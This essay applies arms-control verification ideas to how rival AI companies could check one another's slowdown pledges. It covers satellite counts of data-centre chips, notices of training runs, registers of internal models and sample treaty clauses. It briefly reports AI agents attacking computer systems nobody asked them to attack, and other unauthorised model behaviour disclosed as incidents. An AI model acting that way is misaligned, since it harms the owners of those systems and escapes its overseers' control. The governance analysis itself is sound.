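# Arms-control verification categories applied to commitments between AI companies

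## What verification means and what AI companies have promised so far

Arms-control verification is how states check whether the other parties to a weapons treaty are complying. Negotiators developed most of its methods for nuclear and chemical weapons, where each side had reason to cheat and to fear that the other would. AI companies now face a similar problem. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that development of the most capable models should slow down. One of those companies, Anthropic, had already made its own slowdown conditional on proof that its rivals were slowing too. No one has settled what would count as proof between private firms whose product is software. Arms control has the longest record of attempts to prove compliance between rivals, although some of its methods were designed around states and missiles.

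### Monitoring, verification and three ways to check a treaty

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification means judging, from that information and any other evidence, whether the party is complying. For example, photographing a missile base by satellite is monitoring, and concluding that the base holds more missiles than the treaty allows is verification.

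In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) studied how states might police a treaty on AI. In their usage, states can verify an agreement if they could detect non-compliance. They should be able to detect a violation with high probability, and before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Wasil, Reed and colleagues also assume an opponent who is actively hiding something. That assumption is worth keeping for companies, because a procedure that catches honest bookkeeping errors can still miss a deliberate lie.

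Treaties rely on three main kinds of checking.

National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites, which it uses to check another state's compliance with a treaty without entering that state's territory or needing its permission. The United States, for example, used satellites to count Soviet missile silos under SALT I, the 1972 agreements that froze the number of launchers.

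Cooperative transparency measures are declarations, notifications, data exchanges and displays that a party uses to make its own conduct easier to check. Their reliability depends on the party's honesty unless another source confirms them. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged updated figures on their missiles, bombers and warheads twice a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

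In an on-site inspection, inspectors physically enter another party's facilities under agreed rules. This method gives the closest view and places the greatest burden on the inspected party. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, watched member states destroy their declared stockpiles.

Wasil and colleagues use slightly different categories. They count whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence as national technical means, alongside satellites, because all can work without the suspected state's permission. They also add a category for methods that would depend on changes to the chips.

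### What an agreement between AI companies would regulate

A frontier AI company, or lab, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. It makes each model in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The final numbers are called the model weights and are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

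Compute is the processing that AI chips do. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in FLOP, the total count of arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs as of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Labs also use compute for smaller experiments and for running finished models for customers and staff, often on the same kinds of chips.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it has released the model. It has become central to how labs build the next model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic suspects the true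 gain was somewhat lower. The company's timeline of models lists the start of staff access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. A model can therefore speed up a lab's research before anyone outside the lab has used it, and an agreement that covered only released models would not cover that use.

Anthropic also observes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. A limit on the pace of research would therefore have to restrict chips more than headcount. The company worries about a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

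### Why a willing company still needs proof

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The table below shows illustrative results for each lab, with A's listed first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). B reasons in the same way, so both race and end with 1 each, although a joint slowdown would have given them 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a paper in which Amanda Askell and others apply the idea to AI safety. In their account, all the developers would gain from cooperating, but each believes that defecting serves it better.

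Anthropic describes itself as more cooperative than this. In its June 2026 essay, as Felstead reports, the company said that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A company that means this values a joint slowdown above winning alone, so its payoff for racing against a slow rival should fall from 4 to, say, 2. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's slowing. Slowing then yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. If falling behind alone is worth −4 instead of 0, because the company thinks a careless rival in the lead would be a disaster, *p* has to exceed five sixths. Even if both labs have good intentions, neither can observe the other's, so each needs evidence of the other's conduct to raise *p*.

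In the harsher game in the table, evidence of cheating helps only if it changes what the labs do next. Suppose the labs face the same choice every quarter, and each goes back to racing once it catches the other cheating. A lab that cheats gains 1 point for each quarter it goes undetected and loses 2 for each quarter after that, so it ends up worse off if it is caught quickly. This no longer holds if a few undetected quarters are enough to win the race outright, because there are then no later quarters in which to lose points. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic raising this concern, that a bad actor could use a coordinated slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

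A failed call for a pause in 2023 offers some evidence that real labs face this dilemma. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident that the others would follow. The evidence is weakened by another explanation from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Better evidence comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the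 tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately.

Anthropic itself drew the comparison with arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent but said such regimes took decades to build, longer than it thinks AI allows.

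### The September statements

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. Two developments had persuaded him that the industry should slow the growth of capabilities. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm the work, rather than halting training.

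Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access to its internal systems. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments", and Anthropic committed to it unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where laws hinder such agreements. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other.

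The endorsements came within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed working through. Altman came closest to a concrete promise. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. None of the endorsements contained a number or a date, so a rival had nothing definite to check.

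By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", which appears to conflict with Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did. The two positions are compatible if he thinks a sufficiently wide pause will never happen. Still, a rival deciding what to match would want to know whether Anthropic was offering to pause or only to slow down.

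### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (Musk's AI business) and the chip designer Nvidia. All six are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

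1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

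The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord carries no penalty for breaking it. The administration announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Trump described the commitments as morally binding. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks treated it as the industry's acceptance of responsibility.

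The accord originally had no dates, but officials and the companies set some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
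| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to examine whether the company is complying | End of January 2027 |

These pledges are easier to check than the September statements, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by December 31. But they include much less about results. They remain voluntary, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last item is weaker still, because the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

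### Who may check whom

None of these commitments, as reported, gives one company a right to verify another. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises about embedded evaluators to the public. The signatories of the accord made theirs to the President, and under its terms each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. If Meta's auditor found a serious failure, Google would have no right to be told. Companies could come to share such findings at the regular meetings on standards, but those meetings don't give them a right to examine a competitor's records.

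Incident reports also go to the government. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on AI, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Officials would not necessarily pass a warning on to the other labs.

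Felstead describes a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for checks between companies. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, the other developers are notified, and they pause their work on similar models. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The labs would then not need to enter one another's offices.

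### Five sample provisions

Verification methods differ in what they can detect, so a general promise to "slow down" is too vague to test them on. The five hypothetical provisions below are narrower promises that frontier companies could make to one another.

| Provision | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of large training runs | A company starts a run above the agreed size without telling the others, or splits it into stages that each fall just below the threshold. |
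| A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research | A company exceeds the cap and records the excess as safety research or customer service. |
| Agreed tests before a new model enters internal deployment | Engineers start using a new model to write code or run experiments before the tests are complete. |
| Prompt reporting of serious incidents to the other parties | A model breaks into an outside system during testing, and the company tells the other parties months later or never. |
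| Agreed misuse safeguards on released models | A company releases a model that gives help with biological weapons which the agreed safeguards should have blocked. |

The notice provision resembles the rules that Wasil and colleagues consider for states, under which a training run above a set number of FLOP can itself be a violation. The cap on research compute is one way to put a number on the speed limit Amodei called for. It also requires the most interpretation, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as capabilities research (work intended to make models more capable), and a single experiment may serve both capability and safety. The testing and incident provisions concern events that can happen entirely inside a company. Misuse safeguards are the easiest for outsiders to observe, since a rival can open an account and try the released model.

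## National technical means: checking from outside without permission

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972) restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) set the SALT I freeze on missile launchers. Neither agreement gave inspectors from one country the right to enter the other. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the two governments presumably used spies as well as satellites to check compliance.

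### Three rules in one article

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement are almost word for word the same. Each contains three rules:

1. Each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal", in keeping with international law.
2. Neither party may interfere with the other's national technical means.
3. Neither party may use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by those means.

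The rule against interference protects the sensor, so it bans blinding a satellite with a laser. Covering a missile silo would leave the satellite working but make its photographs of the silo useless, so a separate rule bans concealment. Garwin and Sagdeev, two physicists who wrote about verifying the ABM Treaty, credit the treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting this kind of observation and banning interference with it.

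The concealment rule exempted each side's current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep doing so. This evidently worried the American delegation. Six days before the signing, it put on record the importance it attached to applying Article V to submarines at their berths or being fitted out. The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where either government could raise ambiguous conduct or unintended interference.

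### What satellites could count

Reliance on satellites influenced what the negotiators chose to limit. Satellites could spot a missile silo, which is large, fixed and slow to build, but not a warhead, which is small enough to fit inside a missile's nose. The *Interim Agreement* therefore limited launchers. It barred new fixed silos after 1 July 1972, when the United States had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The parties also agreed that a modernised silo could be at most 10 to 15 percent larger than before, which made it harder to put a heavier missile in an existing silo.

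Truck-mounted missiles were hard to verify because they move. The United States cited this difficulty when it sought to ban them, but the Soviet Union refused. The final text left them out, and the United States could only declare that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

Counting launchers also left a gap, because one missile can carry several warheads. *SALT II* (1979) closed part of it with a counting rule. Once either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it held. Similarly, an aircraft of a heavy-bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features indicating that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six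 months. These rules overcounted some weapons, but they could be applied without looking inside any.

### The dispute over encrypted missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, to the ground. The Soviet Union did not disclose its missiles' specifications, so American analysts worked them out from observed flights and telemetry intercepted by listening stations, as the press report *Two Sticking Points of SALT* explains. When Soviet engineers began to encrypt the telemetry, the analysts could still watch the missiles fly but learned much less about their design.

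The United States first complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, while SALT I was in force. The dispute intensified in December 1978, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was negotiating SALT II with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. On 23 December, Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that he had told Gromyko a Soviet practice of 29 July would impede verification even under Moscow's preferred wording, and that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. While the two men were meeting that month, the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of its heaviest missile, the SS-18 (*Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*). Washington then warned Moscow that concealing data in this way would violate the new treaty, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*.

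The SALT II compromise let each side encrypt, except "whenever such denial impedes verification". The text does not list the measurements that had to stay readable. *SALT Shakers*, an article in the CIA's files, says the rule was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt and because a more precise rule would have forced the United States to reveal what it could intercept. An American official who complained about missing measurements would likewise have told Moscow which ones mattered. An American participant, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, later described the December concession as giving in to a "Catch 22".

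SALT II, which the United States never ratified, allowed each side one new type of long-range missile. Washington thought the SS-25 was a second new Soviet type, while Moscow said it was a modernised old one. The answer depended partly on weights that photographs could not show. *Violating SALT*, a Heritage Foundation advocacy paper critical of Moscow, said that more than 90 percent of SS-25 test data was encrypted. American officials eventually counted 72 deployed SS-25s, and the two governments still disagreed about whether the treaty allowed any of them.

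Only the concealment rule gave American officials recognised grounds to complain about the encryption. It also gave them a forum for doing so, but its wording was too vague to settle the argument.

### What a rival can see of a data centre

AI companies can buy satellite images of each other's data centres, so they do not need their own spy satellites. The research group Epoch AI already publishes estimates for 96 AI data centres, using images from commercial suppliers such as Airbus and Vantor. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each one, and use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed and so how much electricity its computers can use.

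Public records provide details that images don't show. Backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often includes the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints. Building permits give planned completion dates. Suppliers and landlords disclose more in earnings calls and annual reports. To guess which chips are inside a data center, Epoch AI uses its estimates of who has bought which chips and assumes that chips go into service about three months after sale.

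Rival companies may well be monitoring each other's data centres by satellite already. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells a satellite-based model of data-centre activity to private companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The method also works across borders. In November 2026 analysts estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*).

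Coverage is far from complete. Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Permit records are also incomplete. Willison (2026) recounts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that the gas turbines at Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee built by xAI, at first ran without Clean Air Act permits because the operator had classed them as temporary.

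Wasil and colleagues consider more deliberate evasion by states, such as building underground or pumping waste heat into a lake. A private company would probably find this harder, since it needs planning permission, a power supply and thousands of contractors, any of whom could reveal the project. But it has easier ways to hide, such as renting space in someone else's building.

### From megawatts to chips

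OpenAI's largest known site, Stargate Abilene in Texas, is a good case for a worked estimate because several sources describe it. The estimate starts with the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. The figures below are mainly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and its methodology.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings in use | 8 | Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed six in September 2026; Epoch AI infers the last two from the pace of construction |
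| IT power per building | 103 MW | A figure from Crusoe, the site's developer, which matches Oracle's total of 618 MW for six buildings |
| Power per chip | 1,200 W | Assumes that every chip is an Nvidia B200 at its maximum rating |
| Overhead | 1.74 | Epoch AI's allowance for other processors, memory, networking and power losses |

The site's IT power is 8 × 103 = 824 MW. Each chip accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts, so the estimate is 824,000,000 ÷ 2,088, or about 395,000 chips.

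Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 chips per building (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026)), or 400,000 for the site. This agrees with the estimate based on power, but Crusoe also supplied the power figure, so the agreement confirms the conversion from power to chips but does not test whether power can be measured from overhead imagery. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Applied here, that gives a range of roughly 280,000 to 550,000 chips.

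The estimate also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI thinks Abilene also contains the newer B300, and if every chip drew 1,400 watts, the count would fall to about 338,000. At older sites, the same method can undercount. Colossus 1, the first of two data centres under that name, has more than 220,000 chips on a little over 300 MW, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. An analyst who applied Abilene's 2,088 watts per chip to 300 MW would get only 144,000, because Colossus 1 mixes Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 (TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*), and the older ones use less power.

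### Whose chips, and for what

Even an exact count of a data centre's chips would not identify the company using them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the parent company of its rival xAI, which continued to run its own models at Colossus 2 (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). If the companies had kept the lease secret, a competitor counting chips from above could have attributed more than 220,000 of them to the wrong lab. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' data centre rental arrangements are often secret, including how much of a given site they use.

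Neighbouring buildings can also have different users. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. An observer looking from above could easily mistake Microsoft's site for part of OpenAI's campus.

The purpose of the computing is even harder to see, because the same site can handle experiments, training and customers' requests (Epoch AI). Anthropic announced that Colossus 1 would improve capacity for its paying subscribers, but the roof would look the same if Anthropic used the chips to train a model instead.

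### Advance notice of a training run

Suppose rival labs promise to tell one another before starting any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the largest runs of 2024. Abilene's chips have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. At an assumed 40% of that peak, the whole site could finish such a run in about two weeks, and a quarter of the site could finish it in about eight.

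A rival watching from outside would have known for a long time that OpenAI was acquiring this ability. Construction crews began clearing land at Abilene by May 2024, and the first building was fully operational around September 2025, sixteen months later. But the rival would not see the run begin, even with more frequent photographs, because the visible equipment stays the same.

Electricity use might help a little. Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a long stretch near the maximum could be a clue, though heavy customer demand might produce the same pattern. Getting the readings is the larger problem, because Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could obtain grid data through espionage or install measuring devices, but a company cannot lawfully spy on a competitor's power supply.

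A lab could also divide the run among several sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI treaties warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against cheating, especially as distributed training and algorithms improve. Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with a smaller run that stays below the threshold.

Other outside evidence becomes available only after a training run is over. Rivals can test a company's public products to learn what its models can do, and they can try to infer the scale of training from a released model. They can't test a model that the company keeps internal.

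Remote observation alone therefore cannot verify the notice provision. It can set a rough upper limit on what a company could train at its known sites, and it can expose a false claim that a large new site does not exist. The parties could make remote observation more useful by changing the promise, as the SALT negotiators did when they limited silos. They could require notice of every new data centre above 100 MW and count each one as a possible training site, whatever its owner says it is for. Outsiders could check much of that. However, the rule would also count sites built only to serve customers, so it could disrupt commercial activity in a way that limits on missile silos did not. Tracking individual chips would be more exact but would need their owners' cooperation.

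### When looking is unlawful

The 1972 treaties gave each state an explicit right to watch the other. Private companies have no such right, and an American court has ruled against one form of watching.

In March 1969 two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a DuPont chemical plant under construction in Beaumont, Texas, and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. DuPont had developed a secret process for making methanol. Parts of the plant still had no roof, and DuPont alleged that a skilled person could work out the process from the photographs. The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace and had not trespassed or breached any confidence.

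The appeals court sided with DuPont in *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970). Applying Texas law, the judges held that aerial photography, "from whatever altitude", was an improper way to discover trade secrets exposed during construction. They reasoned that putting a roof over the unfinished plant would have been an enormous expense to prevent "nothing more than a school boy's trick". The ruling decided only that DuPont had a valid claim, not how much the Christophers owed. The judges also thought that DuPont could stop the unnamed client from using what it had learned, so buying pictures through an intermediary may not protect a company from legal action.

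It is uncertain how far this ruling applies to data centres. The opinion leaves competitors "breathing room" to observe one another, and expressly lets them compare prices and take apart finished products. It protects companies against spying they could not reasonably have anticipated, and every data-centre developer now knows that commercial satellites pass overhead. Fans and generators also reveal far less than an exposed chemical process. Counting them from a satellite image is therefore probably lawful, but sending a drone over a half-built hall to learn how a rival arranges its cooling or cabling is much closer to what the Christophers did. The question matters in practice because Texas has more of the sites that Epoch AI covers than any other state.

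A deeper conflict is that SALT forbade concealment that impeded verification, while under the court's rule a company loses trade-secret protection if it "fails to take reasonable precautions" to keep its secret. A lab that gave its rivals a blanket promise not to hide things might therefore weaken its own legal position. The court also treated permission as decisive, which suggests that companies can resolve the conflict by consenting in writing to limited observation.

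### Clauses that companies could sign

An agreement that adapted Article XII for AI companies might read as follows:

1. Each company may observe the others' data centres from outside, using satellite and aerial images, public records and data that it can lawfully buy. The others consent and will not sue over this as theft of trade secrets. They keep their rights in everything else, including any design secret that an image happens to reveal.
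2. No company will block, jam or mislead this observation. No company will buy up images to keep them from the others, or press an image seller, landlord or permit office to withhold what it would normally release.
3. No company will hide the size, power supply, cooling equipment or main user of a data centre above 100 MW. Companies may keep ordinary roofs, fences and computer security, but they may not keep secret who rents such a site, even where that is already normal practice.

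The last clause differs from the 1972 text in two ways. It omits the general exception for current practices, because secret leases are a current practice and the exception would permit them. It also lists what must stay visible, whereas the SALT II negotiators banned only encryption that "impedes verification". With a list, a company could complain that a fact was missing without explaining how it had noticed.

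The labs could not grant all of this permission themselves, because they often rent their data centers. OpenAI uses the data center in Abilene, but Oracle owns the chips and Crusoe developed the site, and neither Oracle nor Crusoe signed the White House Accord. A landlord that has not consented could still sue over its own secrets, so each lab would have to write the same permission into its leases.

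## Cooperative transparency measures: declarations, notifications and audited accounts

If rival labs signed the observation clauses above, they could count one another's chips fairly well but would still not know what the chips were doing. Arms-control negotiators had the same problem with warheads because satellites could not see inside a missile. Later treaties dealt with this by requiring each government to report on its own forces in enough detail for the other side to check the reports.

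### What governments had to report

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Twice a year, each government declared its total and the number on missiles at each base, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Between declarations, the two sides notified each other of changes. The department counted 43 types of notification.

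One type of notification required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left its Votkinsk factory, and to report again when the missile reached its destination. This made the missile easier to follow by satellite (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Each missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, which was included in notifications and could be confirmed by inspectors on site (US State Department (2010) fact sheet). American analysts could therefore follow a single missile from factory to base, and a missile with no recorded history would have been suspicious.

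The two sides also exchanged telemetry from an equal number of missile tests, up to five a year. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had required them to share nearly all their missile-test telemetry. The Arms Control Association says the requirement changed because New START did not restrict new types of missile, so the parties had less need for data on missile design.

START I also dealt with mobile missiles, a problem the SALT negotiators had failed to solve. It allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on mobile launchers (US State Department, *Treaty Articles*). If one government asked, the other had to open the shelter roofs at part of a mobile-missile base and leave the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them, where satellites could count them. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, each side had five days to report any change in its declared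 data, with the date and location of the change.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI companies because it covers private industry. A country that joins has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds, with quantities and locations. Each year it must also report on civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Private firms own many of these plants, and many of the chemicals have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can be made into mustard gas. The plant's owner gives the figures to its government, which passes them to the convention's international inspectorate.

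### Why a declaration that may be false still helps

A government that is cheating can lie in its declaration, but it has to make a specific claim that inspectors can check. New START, for example, capped the total number of warheads and left each side free to distribute them among its missiles. If American inspectors had found six warheads on a Russian missile, that alone would not have shown that Russia was cheating. If Russia had declared four for that missile, however, finding six would have been evidence of a false declaration. The US State Department argued that the risk of such a discovery could deter Russia from making false declarations.

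Russia stopped sending data and notifications under New START on 28 February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. In its assessment for 2024, the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. However, it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It could not certify compliance, although it admitted that data and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty. Satellites and other intelligence were enough to rule out a large violation, but ruling out a small one required declarations and inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the exchange still suspended.

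Accurate declarations can also be incomplete. Baker found that an early system of nuclear safeguards, designed mainly to check declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. For AI companies, the equivalent mistake would be to audit declared chips without checking for undeclared ones.

Even imprecise outside observation can help with that question. The estimate for Stargate Abilene in the previous section ranged from 280,000 to 550,000 chips, a range far too wide to establish how OpenAI uses them. But if OpenAI declared only 150,000 chips there, its rivals would have good reason to demand an explanation.

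### Notices and registers for AI companies

Advance notice of large training runs could be modeled on the Votkinsk rule. Before starting a run above the agreed size, a company could tell the other parties the planned FLOP, start date and expected length. It could also assign the run an identifier, which the resulting model would keep through testing, internal use and release. A rule like START I's five-day limit would cover runs that grow beyond their original plan.

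Since satellites cannot detect the start of a training run, rivals would have to compare the notices with evidence that appears later. Suppose a company gives no notice all year and then releases a model that seems to have needed well over 10^27 FLOP. The other parties could ask when it trained the model and why it had not notified them. The company could more easily avoid these questions if it had made only a general promise to be open.

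The natural declaration for the provision on agreed tests is a register of models in internal deployment. Each entry would give the model's identifier, the date it passed the tests and the date staff began using it. If staff began using a model before it passed, the company's own entry would show the breach. Anthropic's timeline already gives the date staff gained access to Mythos Preview. The register would show that a model exists but not how many copies are running, because software is much easier to copy than a missile.

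Companies could also exchange detailed results from the agreed tests, much as the United States and Russia exchanged telemetry from missile launches. They should fix the number of exchanges in advance. Under New START, the parties had to agree each year on how many launches to cover, and the State Department reported that no exchange took place when Russia refused to discuss the number.

Incident reporting has begun, but mainly to the public. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised model behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI decides which incidents to publish, so rivals cannot tell whether it has left any out. An agreement could define which events require a notice and set a deadline, so that failing to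 report one would be a breach.

A published risk report is a broader declaration in which a company explains what it thinks its models could do and why it considers its safeguards adequate. Outsiders can test some of these claims on released models, but only an assessor with access to internal models can check claims about them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum already shares

AI companies do have one channel for telling rivals about risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

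- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including model evaluations, safety research and planning for incidents. By February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. That would be useful for the White House Accord because xAI and Nvidia signed it but are not among the six members.

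The Frontier Model Forum's published terms do not require members to announce training runs, report compute shares or list internal models. A commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether or how members enforce it.

The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and relies on trust, from incident reporting, in which a defined event triggers a formal notice to a government. The sample provision on incidents combines the two, because a defined event would trigger a notice to rivals rather than to a government. The Forum's confidential channel and antitrust safeguards would make it convenient for such notices, but the Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or competitive harm. A lab that now volunteers a new jailbreak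 might hesitate if the same channel could be used to accuse it of a breach. Keeping compulsory notices separate would be safer, perhaps by sending them to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

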